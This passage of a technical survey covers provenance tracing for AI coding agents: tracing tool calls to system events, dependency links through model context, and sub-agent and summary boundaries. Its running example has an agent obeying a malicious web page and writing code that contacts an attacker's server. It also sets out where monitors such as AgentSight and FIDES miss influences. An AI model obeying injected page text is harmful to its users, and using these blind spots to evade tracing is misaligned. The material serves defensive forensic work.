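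A tool call should therefore be recorded as a label on its child processes, which are already separate nodes with their own inputs. If an agent runs `pytest && cp a.txt b.txt` as one call, merging everything in the call into one node would make `b.txt` depend on every file the tests read. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which analyzes the logs of several coding agents, splits such commands at the `&&` and classifies each part separately.

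A single call can also contain several others, as when Codex runs a script in which the model combines tool calls. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an experimental version of this feature. If the runtime records only the outer call, all the inner reads and writes fall into one unit, which creates the same false dependencies as MPI's larger units. Recording the inner calls separately would solve this.

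### Commands in child processes

Most shell commands are easy to assign to a tool call. The runtime creates a child process for the command, and the tracer labels that process and all its descendants with the call's identifier. All reads and writes by these processes belong to the call. The tracer also has to detect when processes exit, because Linux reuses process IDs.

This requires some way to connect the first process to the call. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this, but to limit the memory that each call uses. It adds a small wrapper around `bash`, with no changes to the agent. For each command, the wrapper creates a temporary cgroup, a kernel feature that groups processes so that Linux can limit or measure them together. It moves the command into this group and removes the group when the command exits.

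A cgroup is also a good label for tracing because new processes start in their parent's group and normally stay there, even if the parent exits and Linux assigns them a new parent. The group's name contains a process ID and a time but no call identifier, so an investigator would still have to match it to the runtime's record, probably by time and command text.

In tests with Claude Code, shell commands took 81% of tool time with one model and 99% with another, so the wrapper would cover most tool time. It would not cover file edits that the runtime makes directly.

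### Edits inside the runtime

Agents differ in how often they edit files this way. Mini-SWE-Agent does everything through the shell, so process ancestry is enough to match events to tool calls. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, writing and editing files. In Hong's tests, more than half the calls in CAMEL and Agno went through the frameworks' own wrappers instead of recognizable shell commands.

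When the runtime itself writes a file, the kernel attributes the write to the same process that handles every other call. The runtime therefore has to pass the call's identifier along with the work. In Python, a new asynchronous task receives a copy of the current context variables, and Node.js has a similar feature, `AsyncLocalStorage`. The runtime can store the identifier in either one when a call begins and add a marker to the system log before each file operation.

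The marker also has to reach the thread that makes the system call. Node.js runs most asynchronous file operations on a small pool of worker threads, so this thread is usually not the one running the agent's code. If the marker isn't passed to the worker thread, the tracer may assign the write to whichever tool call last used that thread. The graph would then show a false dependency on that tool call and omit the real one. MPI's delegators solve the same problem in Firefox.

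An investigator who can't modify the runtime could match the two logs as ALchemist does. If the runtime's log shows that call 12 was editing `client.py` when the kernel's log shows the runtime writing to that file, the investigator can attribute the write to call 12. The match is ambiguous only if two calls change the same file at once, which many runtimes prevent. Presumably to avoid corrupting files, Gemini CLI runs edits one at a time and the coding agent Pi keeps a queue for each file.

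Matching by file name can still miss inputs that don't appear in the arguments. After each edit, OpenCode adds error messages from a language server, a background program that checks code as it changes. Those messages may depend on many other files in the project. Gemini CLI's edit tool can call a model to repair an edit that didn't match the file.

### Tool servers that stay running

Eight of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied support the Model Context Protocol. A local tool server often starts once and answers calls for the rest of the session. For each call, the runtime only has to send a request through a pipe and read the response.

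The dependency explosion now occurs in the server. Suppose the server handles 100 calls, reading one file and returning one result for each. Under the conservative rule, the last result depends on all 100 files, even if the runtime marks where each call begins and ends.

The server needs its own units, one for each request, and each unit must be matched to a call in the runtime. A trace identifier sent with each request can link the two. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the July 28, 2026 version of the protocol specification standardizes the names of the fields that carry this identifier. A trace that begins in the runtime can then continue through the server and on to any service the server calls.

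This works only if the server's developers use the fields, and it labels only the steps that the server reports. To label system calls as well, the server would have to add markers to the kernel's log, much as a runtime does for its own edits. Labeling system calls matters because a local server is an ordinary program that, as Zhang points out, runs under the host's account. It may open files unrelated to the arguments it received.

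Request units can also miss real dependencies. If a server caches a web page during one call and uses the cached copy in a later call, the later call's unit contains no read of the page.

### AgentSight's matching from the outside

AgentSight, the 2025 system by Zheng and colleagues, tries to connect model replies to system events without help from the runtime. It attaches probes to the encryption library to read decrypted traffic between the runtime and the model provider. Replies arrive in fragments, so it first reassembles them. It also uses eBPF to record new processes, opened files and network connections, and it discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.

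AgentSight then matches the two streams using process ancestry, timing and arguments. Ancestry links a child process to the agent that started it. AgentSight also looks for actions in a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a reply, and checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears in a later system call. A second model afterward checks the combined trace for suspicious behavior.

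When one of these clues is not enough, AgentSight can sometimes use another. Hong found that a median call to the package installer `pip` takes 4.2 seconds, far longer than the window. But if AgentSight sees the installer start within the window, it can use ancestry to link everything the installer does afterward to the call. An edit inside the runtime creates no process, so AgentSight has to rely on timing and arguments.

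Matching events to a tool call by timing fails if the runtime waits before it starts the tool. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. For Codex, they could compare a call's total time with the tool's own running time. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median and 0.24 seconds at the 90th percentile, but 10 seconds at the 99th. They suspect the longest delays come from waiting for approval. If so, the commands would start long after AgentSight's window had closed. These may be the commands an investigator cares about, since people tend to require approval for risky actions.

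Besides the staged attack described earlier, Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and on a team of six coding agents. AgentSight's second model correctly identified the repeated error. For the team, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events after merging, and these showed that agents sometimes delayed each other by locking files.

AgentSight made Claude Code 3.4% slower at exploring a code repository, 4.9% slower at writing code and 0.4% slower at compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Each task's figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without, and model response times vary, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

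The bigger gap is that Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight matches an event to the right reply. Researchers could measure this by repeating ALchemist's first test with recorded tool calls.

### Parallel calls

A single reply can request several tool calls, but this is fairly unusual. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, steps averaged 1.2 calls, and the 99th percentile was four. Some runtimes also limit which calls can run at once. Claude Code runs calls in parallel only if their tools are marked as safe for it, such as tools that search or read files. OpenHands, another coding agent, runs one call at a time by default, while OpenCode has no limit.

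Suppose one call runs the tests while another formats `notes.md`. Each command has its own child process, so a tracer can use process ancestry to tell their events apart. A tracer that used only time would assign the tests' file reads to both calls, and `notes.md` would falsely depend on the test files. If it assigned each event to only one of the running calls, it would sometimes assign an event to the wrong call and miss a real dependency.

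Edits inside the runtime need a separate marker for each task. Agent-Warden uses one marker for all threads of a process, so two parallel edits would have the same marker.

### A shell that stays open

Mini-SWE-Agent starts a new shell for every call, so changing directory in one call doesn't affect the next. Other runtimes can keep a terminal session open across calls, which makes process ancestry misleading because commands from later calls still descend from the call that opened the shell.

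For example, an agent opens a shell in call 1, reads a malicious web page in call 5 and types a command from the page into the shell in call 9. The command writes a file. Ancestry assigns the file to call 1, before the agent had seen the page, so a backward query from the file misses the page. The file also gains false dependencies on whatever the shell read for calls 2 to 8.

The tracer should therefore begin a new unit each time the runtime sends a command to the shell. This removes the false dependencies and connects the file to call 9. But the shell keeps variables in memory between calls. If call 3 loads a server address from a file into a variable and call 9 uses that variable, the new boundary hides a real dependency. The tracer could keep a link for the shell's variables and working directory, just as MPI keeps one for Vim's clipboard.

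Long-running commands raise a related problem. Codex's `write_stdin` tool sends input to a command that an earlier call started, or waits for it. It accounts for about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time, and for 304 of those calls' 342 hours of running time. So for most of this time, the call in progress was not the one that had started the command. Matching by time would assign the command's work to the call that was waiting for it. Matching by ancestry assigns the work correctly, as long as the tracer also adds a link whenever `write_stdin` sends text, because that text can change what the program does next.

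### A development server

A coding agent often starts a local web server in one tool call and tests it in later ones. The call that starts the server may return within a second, while the server runs for hours. If the tracer closes the unit when the call returns, it cannot assign the server's later writes to any unit, and the graph omits real dependencies.

If the tracer keeps the unit open, it makes the opposite error and records false dependencies. Suppose the server handles a request from call 10 and saves some data, then handles an unrelated request from call 20 and writes to a log. Because the server is one process, the log entry appears to depend on the request from call 10 as well.

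OmegaLog or BEEP could split many such servers by request. The graph would then connect call 20 to its own request through the local network connection. The tracer must also include the call that started the server and any edits to the code it loads, since both can affect every response.

### A script written in one call and run in another

Suppose call 7 writes `migrate.py`, a script that deletes old records from `users.db`, and call 8 runs it. Call 8's arguments contain only `python migrate.py`, which doesn't mention the database. Process ancestry correctly assigns the deletion to call 8, but call 7 wrote the instructions.

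Call 7 wrote the script file and a process in call 8 read it, so an ordinary provenance graph contains the path between them. A tracer that follows only process ancestry would miss this dependency. Cui and colleagues note that the AgentSight paper doesn't specify a rule for passing influence from a written file to an independent process that reads it later. AgentSight's argument matching may not help either, since the name `users.db` appears in the reply that requested call 7, possibly long before the script runs.

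The file link matters even more if a person runs the script the next day, because the new process doesn't descend from the agent and the file is the only connection between them.

### A scheduled job

An agent can use `cron`, the standard Linux scheduler, to run a command every night. The tool call finishes as soon as `crontab` saves the schedule. Hours later, the `cron` service starts the command, so the new process descends from `cron` and not from the agent. A tracer that relies on ancestry or timing misses the dependency. The same can happen when an agent asks Docker to start a container, because a background service creates the new process.

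The ordinary graph has a path through the schedule file, which `cron` reads. But `cron` is also a long-lived process that reads other users' schedules. Under the conservative rule, every job it starts depends on every schedule it has read by then, so the graph links the agent to many unrelated jobs as well as the nightly command. To keep only the link to the nightly command, the tracer would have to treat each job as a unit and match its command to the schedule entry it came from.

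Schedulers built into a runtime make scheduled runs easier to trace to a tool call. OpenClaw saves the definition of each job and keeps a separate log of its runs, with times and outcomes. An investigator can use the job's identifier to match a run to its definition, then search the transcripts for the call that created the job. Some jobs run in the main conversation and others in their own session, so the run may be in a different transcript from the call that scheduled it.

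## How the model's context links one tool call to the next

Even if a tracer assigns every system event to the right tool call, the graph still lacks the links between calls that run through the model's context. A call's result stays in the context after the call ends. In the seven-step session, the agent fetches a web page in step 2 and writes `client.py` in step 4. The page influences the file only because its text is in the context when the model writes the code. The kernel's log contains a connection to the website, encrypted traffic with the model provider and a file write, but no entry shows that the page affected the write.

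If tool calls are the units, the tracer has to determine which earlier results each new call depended on. BEEP and ProTracer each have a rule for data that stays in memory between units, but neither rule works for a model's context.

### The context under BEEP's and ProTracer's rules

BEEP discards memory links through any object that all passes share, such as Apache's log buffer, so it would also discard links through the model's context. Losing the log buffer links does no harm, because an old log entry has no effect on Apache's next reply, but losing the context links would remove all four real dependencies in the agent's session.

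BEEP keeps the links for Apache's requests because each request has its own block of memory, and an agent's runtime might also give each message its own block. But the runtime reads every message so far to build a prompt, so each step rereads all the blocks that the previous step read. BEEP would either reject these reads because they repeatedly access the same blocks, or keep them and link each step to all earlier ones.

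ProTracer empties a unit's taint set when the unit begins and relies on watched memory to restore whatever the unit still depends on. If nobody marks the context as watched memory, the reset loses real dependencies, so the log entry for `client.py` lists only the runtime process and omits the page. If someone does mark it, the reset has no effect, because step 4 reads the context, regains every source from steps 1 to 3, and passes them all to step 5.

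Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, argue that every token (a word or part of a word) in a shared context could be a cause of every later action. They consider this a worse dependency explosion than the one BEEP was designed to address. If each tool result counts as one input, the number of possible links is the same as under the conservative rule. But a server has points where one request ends and the next begins, while an agent's context has none until the runtime empties it.

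HANSARD is a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents. It would divide the context by source and narrow down the possible links in three stages. The first compares wording and meaning. If the investigator has access to the model's internals, the second uses attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model weighted each part of its input. The third removes an input and reruns the agent, and only this stage counts as evidence of a cause. Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the stages would work together.

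### Four rules for the seven-step session

The conservative rule gave 11 input-output pairs for the runtime's three changes in the session, four of which were real. The table compares four ways to draw links through the context.

| Rule | Links drawn | Real links found | False links | Real links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link each call to the whole context | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Draw no links through the context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
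| Link calls that reuse a copied value | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove each input and run again | 4, in principle | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For the row on copied values, we assume that the agent copies a URL from `config.yaml` into `client.py`. We also assume that `README.md` contains a different URL, and that the agent sends the whole file back when it corrects the spelling. Finally, we assume that neither URL appears in any other tool result and that the name `old_client.py` comes from the user's request.

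This rule misses the link from the page to `client.py` because the agent put the page's instructions into its own code without copying a distinctive value. An investigator who relied on copied values would therefore find nothing linking the malicious page to the code. The rule also misses the link from the test output to the deletion, which is a control dependency. The link for `README.md` is fragile too, because many edit tools send only the misspelled word and its replacement, so the URL wouldn't appear in the call.

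To apply the last rule, the tracer takes the context from just before an action, removes one input and runs the model on the rest to get its next call. Removing the test output leaves no reason in the context to delete the old client. If the tracer removes the page instead, the model should still delete the client because the test output remains. The rule can therefore separate the test output's direct influence on the deletion from the page's indirect influence.

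### Joining the labels of everything in the context

Systems that try to stop agents from leaking secrets or obeying hostile text often link each call to the whole context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that gives each message labels such as trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. The model's reply gets the most restrictive combination of these labels, called their join. A single untrusted message therefore makes every later reply untrusted, along with any tool calls in it.

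A label can also be a set, such as everyone who may have written a piece of text. The join is then the union of the sets. If the sets contain inputs instead of people, a call that follows *k* messages has the label

L(call) = L(1) ∪ L(2) ∪ … ∪ L(*k*)

where L(*i*) is the label of message *i*. The union can only grow as the context gets longer, and it contains every input so far, like the set D(*o*) of the conservative rule. Costa and colleagues use the join because they can't follow labels through a model more precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and says that, for now, the union is all one can assume.

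FIDES limits this problem by keeping some tool results out of the context. If a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass this name to another tool. It can also call an isolated model, which has no tools, to read the contents and store the answer in a new variable.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent fetches the emails, has the isolated model summarize them, and sends the summary without reading the emails itself. The emails determine what the message contains but not whether the agent sends it. FIDES can therefore label the message text untrusted and the decision to send it trusted, which separates a data dependency from a control dependency.

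In the seven-step session, FIDES would hide the page, and an isolated model would write the client code. FIDES would also hide the test output, because the tests ran code based on the page. The agent could still ask the isolated model whether the tests had passed. FIDES records that the answer is yes or no, and a policy can allow such an answer because it carries at most one bit of untrusted information.

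If `README.md` and `config.yaml` are trusted and stay in the context, and the agent asks about the tests just before the deletion, this leaves eight links instead of 11. These include all four real links, and the spelling correction no longer depends on the page. The other four links are false and come from the two trusted files.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. When both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with policy checks, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the checks turned off, FIDES's extra machinery lowered its score by 6.3% compared with the basic agent. These figures measure security and task completion, not how many of the labels were false.

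*Flowsh* (2026), a shell for agents, applies the same rule to commands. Each command starts with the label of the agent's context and gains the labels of the files and network connections it reads. Files keep their labels across sessions, but each file has only one label for all its contents. If the agent used Flowsh to correct `README.md` after reading the malicious page, the whole file would carry the page's label from then on.

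### Matching copied values

An investigator with the runtime's transcript can look for text that appears in a tool result and again in a later call. Matching on ordinary words would link almost every result to every later call, so the investigator has to match on distinctive values.

*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) links tool calls using URLs, absolute paths, file names, hashes and UUIDs (long identifiers that are almost certainly unique). If one of these appears in exactly one tool result and again in the arguments of a later call, the paper adds a "feeds" edge between the two. The paper notes that this edge records reused text and doesn't prove that the result caused the call.

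They used these edges to search long agent histories. They tested this with 2,000 questions about 1,207 synthetic sessions, in which agents ran tools in isolated operating systems. A model that used the feeds edges and six other types retrieved all the relevant passages within 2,048 tokens for 78.4% of the questions. A model of about the same size that ignored the edges did so for 72.8%. For questions that needed several separate facts, the difference was 12.8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the feeds edges.

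Copied values are therefore a useful guide to related steps. However, nobody had marked the true dependencies in these sessions, so the study couldn't measure how many feeds edges were false or how many true dependencies had no edge.

*CONTEXTRENDER* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) uses copied values to choose which old tool results to keep in a limited context. It looks for strings of at least six characters that contain a digit, capital letter, underscore, hyphen or period, and ignores ordinary capitalized words. When such a string reappears in a later reply or call, it links the string to the first tool result that contained it.

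In one example, an agent looked up three roommates' contact details at turn 8 and used two of the email addresses at turns 15 and 16. At turn 18 it needed the third. Selecting results by age or by relevance to the current step would have dropped the contact list by then, but its use at turns 15 and 16 was a reason to keep it.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, adding reuse to age and relevance kept more reused results in the context until the agent needed them. With 6,000 tokens of history, the share rose from 61.6% to 87.2% overall and from 22.7% to 68.5% for results more than 25 turns old. But Kashmira and colleagues counted a result as reused only if the model repeated one of its identifiers exactly, so these figures leave out paraphrases and decisions.

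In the same study, agents with the shortened history did better than agents with the full history in seven of nine comparisons, and were at most 2.3% worse in the other two. If an agent can do without most of its old tool results, most of the links to them under the whole-context rule are probably false.

The two matching methods differ when a value appears more than once. Suppose `README.md` and `config.yaml` contain the same server address, and the agent takes it from `config.yaml`. The method of Wang, Ju and colleagues would draw no edge, because two tool results contain the address. ContextRender would link the address to `README.md`, which the agent read first, so it would miss the real dependency and add a false one.

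ContextRender can also attribute something the user wrote to a tool result. If `README.md` mentioned `old_client.py`, ContextRender would link `README.md` to the deletion, even though the agent got the name from the user's request. Kashmira and colleagues acknowledge that their links don't establish the original source or a cause. This limitation matters more for deciding which files to restore than for choosing what to keep in a context.

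### Estimating which inputs mattered

Asking the agent what it used would be the simplest way to cover paraphrases and decisions. *Agent-Sentry* requires the agent to list the sources of each argument and say whether it copied, derived or generated the value, though its developers don't fully trust these reports. HANSARD would store an agent's explanation of its own behavior but draw no causal links from it, because research has found that such explanations often leave out what influenced the model.

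In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) instead pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the reply. Costa and colleagues describe the method as identifying the influential messages, then regenerating the reply from those alone. One version selects the inputs by retrieval, and the other uses a *k*-nearest-neighbors language model, which bases its predictions partly on similar stored examples. In an agent setting, the method produced a less restrictive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label in more than 85% of cases.

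Regenerating the reply makes the shorter list of labels believable. If the agent acts on a reply to a prompt that didn't include the page, the page's text can't have influenced that reply directly, even if the method was wrong about which inputs mattered. The page might still have affected which messages the method selected. The method also has to run while the agent is working, so an investigator can't apply it to an old log, where the agent has already acted on replies to the full context.

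NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), analyzes logs after the fact to find whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive tool calls, such as sending an email. It first checks whether the call's arguments contain a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source, share a piece of text with the source, or have a similar meaning. To catch a few hostile lines in a long web page, it also compares the arguments with each part of the page separately.

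If NeuroTaint finds no such trace, it tests for a control dependency. It gives a second model the original context and a copy with the source replaced by a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found". The second model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. This takes only one query per source, averaging 457 tokens, but it relies on the second model correctly predicting what the agent would have done.

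Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contained a real influence.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 influences that required the control test. In ten of its 13 misses overall, the only sign of influence was similar meaning, mostly after the agent had reworded the content several times.

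The false alarms from FIDES are expected, since its rule counts any path from a source to a call as an influence. Its 92 misses are harder to interpret. Forty of them came from four frameworks in which it never reported an influence, whether or not there was one. This looks more like a problem with the test setup than with label joining.

NeuroTaint's own results may somewhat overstate how well it works. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves and labeled each by the influence they meant it to contain. The test also required only one verdict per scenario, whereas someone investigating a long session has to choose among hundreds of inputs.

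*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring influence on a scale. The method slightly changes the model's numerical representation of one part of the prompt and measures how far the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. This would suit an agent that took a little from many sources, though someone would still have to decide how large a shift justifies a link. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't normally give.

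### Running the agent again

RETRO, the recovery system by Kim and colleagues, is a good starting point for the last rule in the table because it already reruns ordinary programs when their inputs have changed. It stops rerunning a process once the process's state matches its state in the original run, for example when the process loads the same program with the same arguments.

This stopping rule wouldn't work for an agent. Once the tracer removes the page, every later prompt lacks it, so no later step has unchanged inputs. The tracer instead has to call the model and compare its reply with the original. If the new reply contains the same spelling correction, the page probably didn't affect that correction.

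A rerun also shouldn't send an email twice, so HANSARD would save every tool response during the original run and return those responses during the replay. But the model may request a call that it didn't make the first time, which has no saved response. RETRO has a similar problem with network connections that it can't repeat, and it pauses to ask the administrator what to do. In ten test scenarios for RETRO, six repairs needed no help, two needed the user to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed the user to redo some operations by hand.

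Removing a tool result from the context doesn't always remove its content. If the model wrote "the page says to use port 8443" in an earlier reply, that sentence remains after the page is removed. The tracer therefore has to treat the model's replies as possible sources and link each reply to the inputs behind it. Otherwise, it could miss the page's influence on a later step.

**Cost.** If an agent alternates between 100 inputs and 100 actions, testing each action against each earlier input takes

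1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050

tests, and each test is at least one model call with a long prompt. A specific question takes fewer. An investigator who already suspects one web page needs at most 100 tests for its direct effects, plus more for anything that those effects influenced in turn. She could also remove several inputs at once and test them separately only if the action changes.

**Random variation.** A model may give different replies to the same prompt, so one changed reply proves little. HANSARD would repeat the replay many times with and without a suspected cause X and calculate

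v(X) = P(harm in a normal replay) − P(harm in a replay without X)

It would count X as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this difference was above a stated threshold.

For example, suppose the agent deletes the old client in 19 of 20 replays with the test output and in 11 of 20 without it. The difference is 0.40, with an approximate interval of 0.16 to 0.64, which is good evidence of an influence. If the agent instead deletes it in 16 of the 20 replays without the test output, the difference is only 0.15, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.35, so 20 replays aren't enough to tell whether the output had an influence. Even with only 20 replays per test, the 5,050 tests take 101,000 model calls, plus 2,000 for the unchanged contexts.

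The tracer can easily check whether a replay includes the deletion. But a new version of `client.py` will almost never match the old one exactly, so the tracer has to compare something more specific, such as whether the code still contacts the attacker's server. Replays also need the original model. Sardianos and colleagues warn that providers of closed models may change them without notice, and that an investigator who can't run a valid replay should make no claim about causes.

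Testing one input at a time can miss dependencies when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose the page and `config.yaml` both contain the server address that the agent used. If the tracer removes one of them, the agent can take the address from the other and write the same code. Neither removal would then change the output, so the graph would omit both inputs.

Removing both inputs together reveals the dependency. HANSARD has a measure for this situation, which Sardianos and colleagues designed for agents that share responsibility for some harm:

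ρ = (v(all together) − sum of v(each alone)) / v(all together)

The same formula applies to a pair of inputs. If removing either input alone has no effect but removing both always changes the result, then ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A value near 1 means that the result depended on the two inputs together, though neither was decisive alone. Testing every pair of inputs in the 100-round session would take another 166,650 tests, and these could still miss an address that appears in three or more inputs.

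A slightly different problem arises if the agent notices that the page is missing and searches for another copy. HANSARD can handle this by holding other events as they were in the original run, which had no second search. That doesn't help with the shared address, because both sources were already in the context.

### Recording the evidence for each link

None of these rules is both cheap and complete, so a practical graph would probably contain links with different kinds of support. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, proposes giving each dependency link one of three grades:

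- *Observed*: the trace shows the access behind the link, such as a step that edits a named file.
- *Declared*: developers added extra logging, which recorded what the step read or wrote.
- *Inferred*: the link rests on a stated assumption. The weakest is that each step used every earlier step.

An observed link can still be false. In tau-bench, a set of database tasks, Zhao links each important write to every earlier read because the trace doesn't show which reads the agent used. GRADE has no separate grade for links that a replay has confirmed, though Zhao notes that another system, EDGE, already makes that distinction.

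Zhao tested whether dependency links help predict which agent runs will fail. If every step depends on all earlier ones, a run of *n* steps always has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so the links add no information beyond the run's length. The observed graphs were much sparser, with median densities between 0.1% and 1.8% of that maximum across the six datasets. Predictions using these graphs improved on those of a simple model based on run size in three of the six datasets.

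But Zhao then rewired the graphs so that each step kept the same number of links to earlier steps but depended on different ones. Within each dataset, the rewired graphs predicted failure about as well as the originals. So the experiment provides no good evidence that the original links pointed to the right steps, although predicting failure is a rather indirect test of this.

A more direct test would compare the links with dependencies that people have marked by hand, but few such datasets exist. As a start, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) annotated ten sessions with 234 links in *AgentTrails*. Their system also separates exact matches, possible matches by meaning, and changes suggested by a language model, so a user can check what each link is based on.

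Grades would help with undoing an agent's changes because they show where a replay is worth running. In the seven-step session, the links from `config.yaml` to `client.py` and from `README.md` to its corrected version would be graded as observed, since the agent copied a URL in both cases. The other nine links would be graded as inferred, including the two real ones that value matching misses.

An owner who learns that the page was malicious doesn't need to test all nine. Three tests cover the page's possible direct effects on `client.py`, the spelling correction and the deletion. If only `client.py` changes, the file links lead to the tests and their output, and two more tests cover the output's possible effects on the correction and the deletion. If all five tests, each repeated enough times, gave the right answers, the owner would remove `client.py` and `report.txt`, restore `old_client.py`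 and keep the spelling correction.

The untested links take up almost no space because the order of the messages already implies them. ProTracer never logs some reads, but it makes sense to keep these links so that the owner can fall back on the full list if a replay is impossible. Zhao hasn't yet tested graphs that mix grades like this.

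## Sub-agents, new sessions and steps with declared inputs as units

Applying ProTracer's reset at each tool call would lose real dependencies, because earlier results stay in the context. But a runtime does start a model on a new context when it creates a sub-agent, begins a new session, or replaces a long history with a summary. A reset is partly justified at these points, because text the model no longer receives can't influence it directly.

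The new context is never quite empty, though. The tracer should therefore replace the old taint set with the sources of whatever text the model starts with. For a sub-agent, that gives

T(start) = T(brief) ∪ T(start-up files)

where the brief is the main agent's written description of the task.

### What a sub-agent receives

In Claude Code, the main agent passes only the brief to a new sub-agent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The sub-agent doesn't get the main agent's conversation or tool results, and it returns only its final report. The sub-agent's messages carry a field, `parent_tool_use_id`, that a tracer could use to label the unit. The sub-agent's tool calls remain smaller units inside that unit, so an investigator could choose between the two levels, as with windows and tabs in MPI.

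According to Anthropic, the runtime also gives most sub-agents the project's instruction files, called `CLAUDE.md`, and a snapshot of the Git repository's status when they start. The main agent may have changed the files or the repository just before. For example, if it wrote a commit message based on a malicious page, the snapshot could carry that message into the sub-agent even though the brief doesn't mention it.

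Some sub-agents start with context from earlier work. A fork copies the whole conversation so far, and Claude can start one on its own unless the user turns this off. A resumed sub-agent keeps everything from its earlier run, so its second job may depend on files it read for its first. A tracer that emptied the taint set in either case would miss real dependencies. The tracer can recognize a fork from the type given in the tool call, and a resumed sub-agent from its ID.

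### The seven-step session with a sub-agent

Suppose the main agent reads `README.md` and then gives steps 2 to 5, from fetching the page to running the tests, to a new sub-agent. The sub-agent reports briefly that the tests passed, and the main agent carries out steps 6 and 7 itself. The direct inputs, excluding the brief for now, are as follows.

| Change | Inputs under the conservative rule | Inputs that mattered directly |
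|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent writes `client.py` | page, `config.yaml` | page, `config.yaml` |
| Main agent corrects `README.md` | `README.md`, report | `README.md` |
| Main agent deletes `old_client.py` | `README.md`, report | report |

The rule now implies six pairs instead of 11, and four of them are still real. The two false pairs link the report to the spelling correction and `README.md` to the deletion.

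This helps less with undo than one would expect from the numbers. The report came from a context that contained the page, so a forward query from the page passes through the report to everything the main agent did afterwards. The query returns the same four changes as before, including the harmless spelling correction. However, only one short text, the report, now connects the page to the main agent, and the owner can read it. If it reads "all tests passed", the owner has no reason to suspect the spelling correction.

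The false link disappears if the main agent corrects the spelling before the report arrives, which can happen because Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default. The rule then implies five pairs, and the query correctly returns `client.py`, `report.txt` and the deletion.

### Adding the brief

The main agent wrote the brief after reading `README.md`. Suppose that file requires every client to retry failed requests three times, and the brief repeats the requirement. The sub-agent never opens `README.md`, but the code it writes in `client.py` retries three times because of that requirement. If the graph leaves out the brief, it has no path from `README.md` to `client.py` and misses the dependency.

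With the brief as a third input to `client.py`, the rule implies seven pairs, and the graph contains the path from `README.md` through the brief to the code. The same path would exist if the brief had contained only "write a client for the API at this address", but the link from `README.md` to the brief would then probably be false.

Malicious text can also spread this way. *Metis* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, warns that untrusted content can pass from a parent's tool result into a child's prompt, or from a child into something the parent writes later. Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers deep, so a single influence might pass through several briefs and reports.

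A brief still makes a long session easier to investigate. Suppose the main agent takes in 100 inputs before it writes the brief, and the sub-agent then makes 50 changes. In one shared context, the rule would link every change to every input, creating 5,000 links. With a brief in between, there are 100 links from the inputs to the brief and 50 from the brief to the changes. If the brief contains only a task and an address that the user supplied, an investigator can rule out nearly all the inputs as sources of the code's content. One of them may still have led the main agent to delegate the task, which would be a control dependency.

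### Limiting what the report can carry

A free-text report can contain almost anything the sub-agent read. Claude Code scans reports for text that resembles its own control messages and may add backslashes or a warning line, but it never removes or rewords anything. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't determine whether content is malicious. The provenance graph therefore has to link the report to all of the sub-agent's sources.

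*AgentSys* (2026) restricts the return message more tightly. Before the tool runs, the main agent declares the structure of the answer. A short-lived worker then reads the raw tool output and returns an object that must match that structure. If the answer to "did the tests pass?" is declared as a single true-or-false value, it can affect the deletion but can't carry instructions from the page. A text field would leave much more room for such instructions.

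*HyMem* (2026) also returns typed messages and discards the private context that produced them. Its filter for tool output keeps source identifiers, dates and evidence snippets, which would help a tracer match a report to its sources. But unless the runtime saves a copy of the discarded context, investigators can't later check which of the sub-agent's inputs shaped its report.

### Summaries of a long context

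Compaction replaces a long conversation with a model-written summary. The old tool results leave the context, but the summary may depend on any of them, so its taint set must start with all their sources.

The seven-step session shows that a count of pairs can be misleading here. Suppose there is no sub-agent, and after step 5 the runtime compacts the context into a summary that records that the tests passed and that `README.md` contains a certain spelling mistake. The summary is then the only direct input of both the correction and the deletion. With the three inputs of `client.py`, that makes only five pairs, of which four are real. But the summary depends on `README.md`, the page, `config.yaml` and the test output, so each of these still has a path to both later changes.

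Compaction helps if the runtime saves the summary. An input that had no effect on the summary can't have influenced later steps through the old context, although it may still reach them through a file. The tracer could therefore test once whether each input affected the summary, instead of testing the input against every later action.

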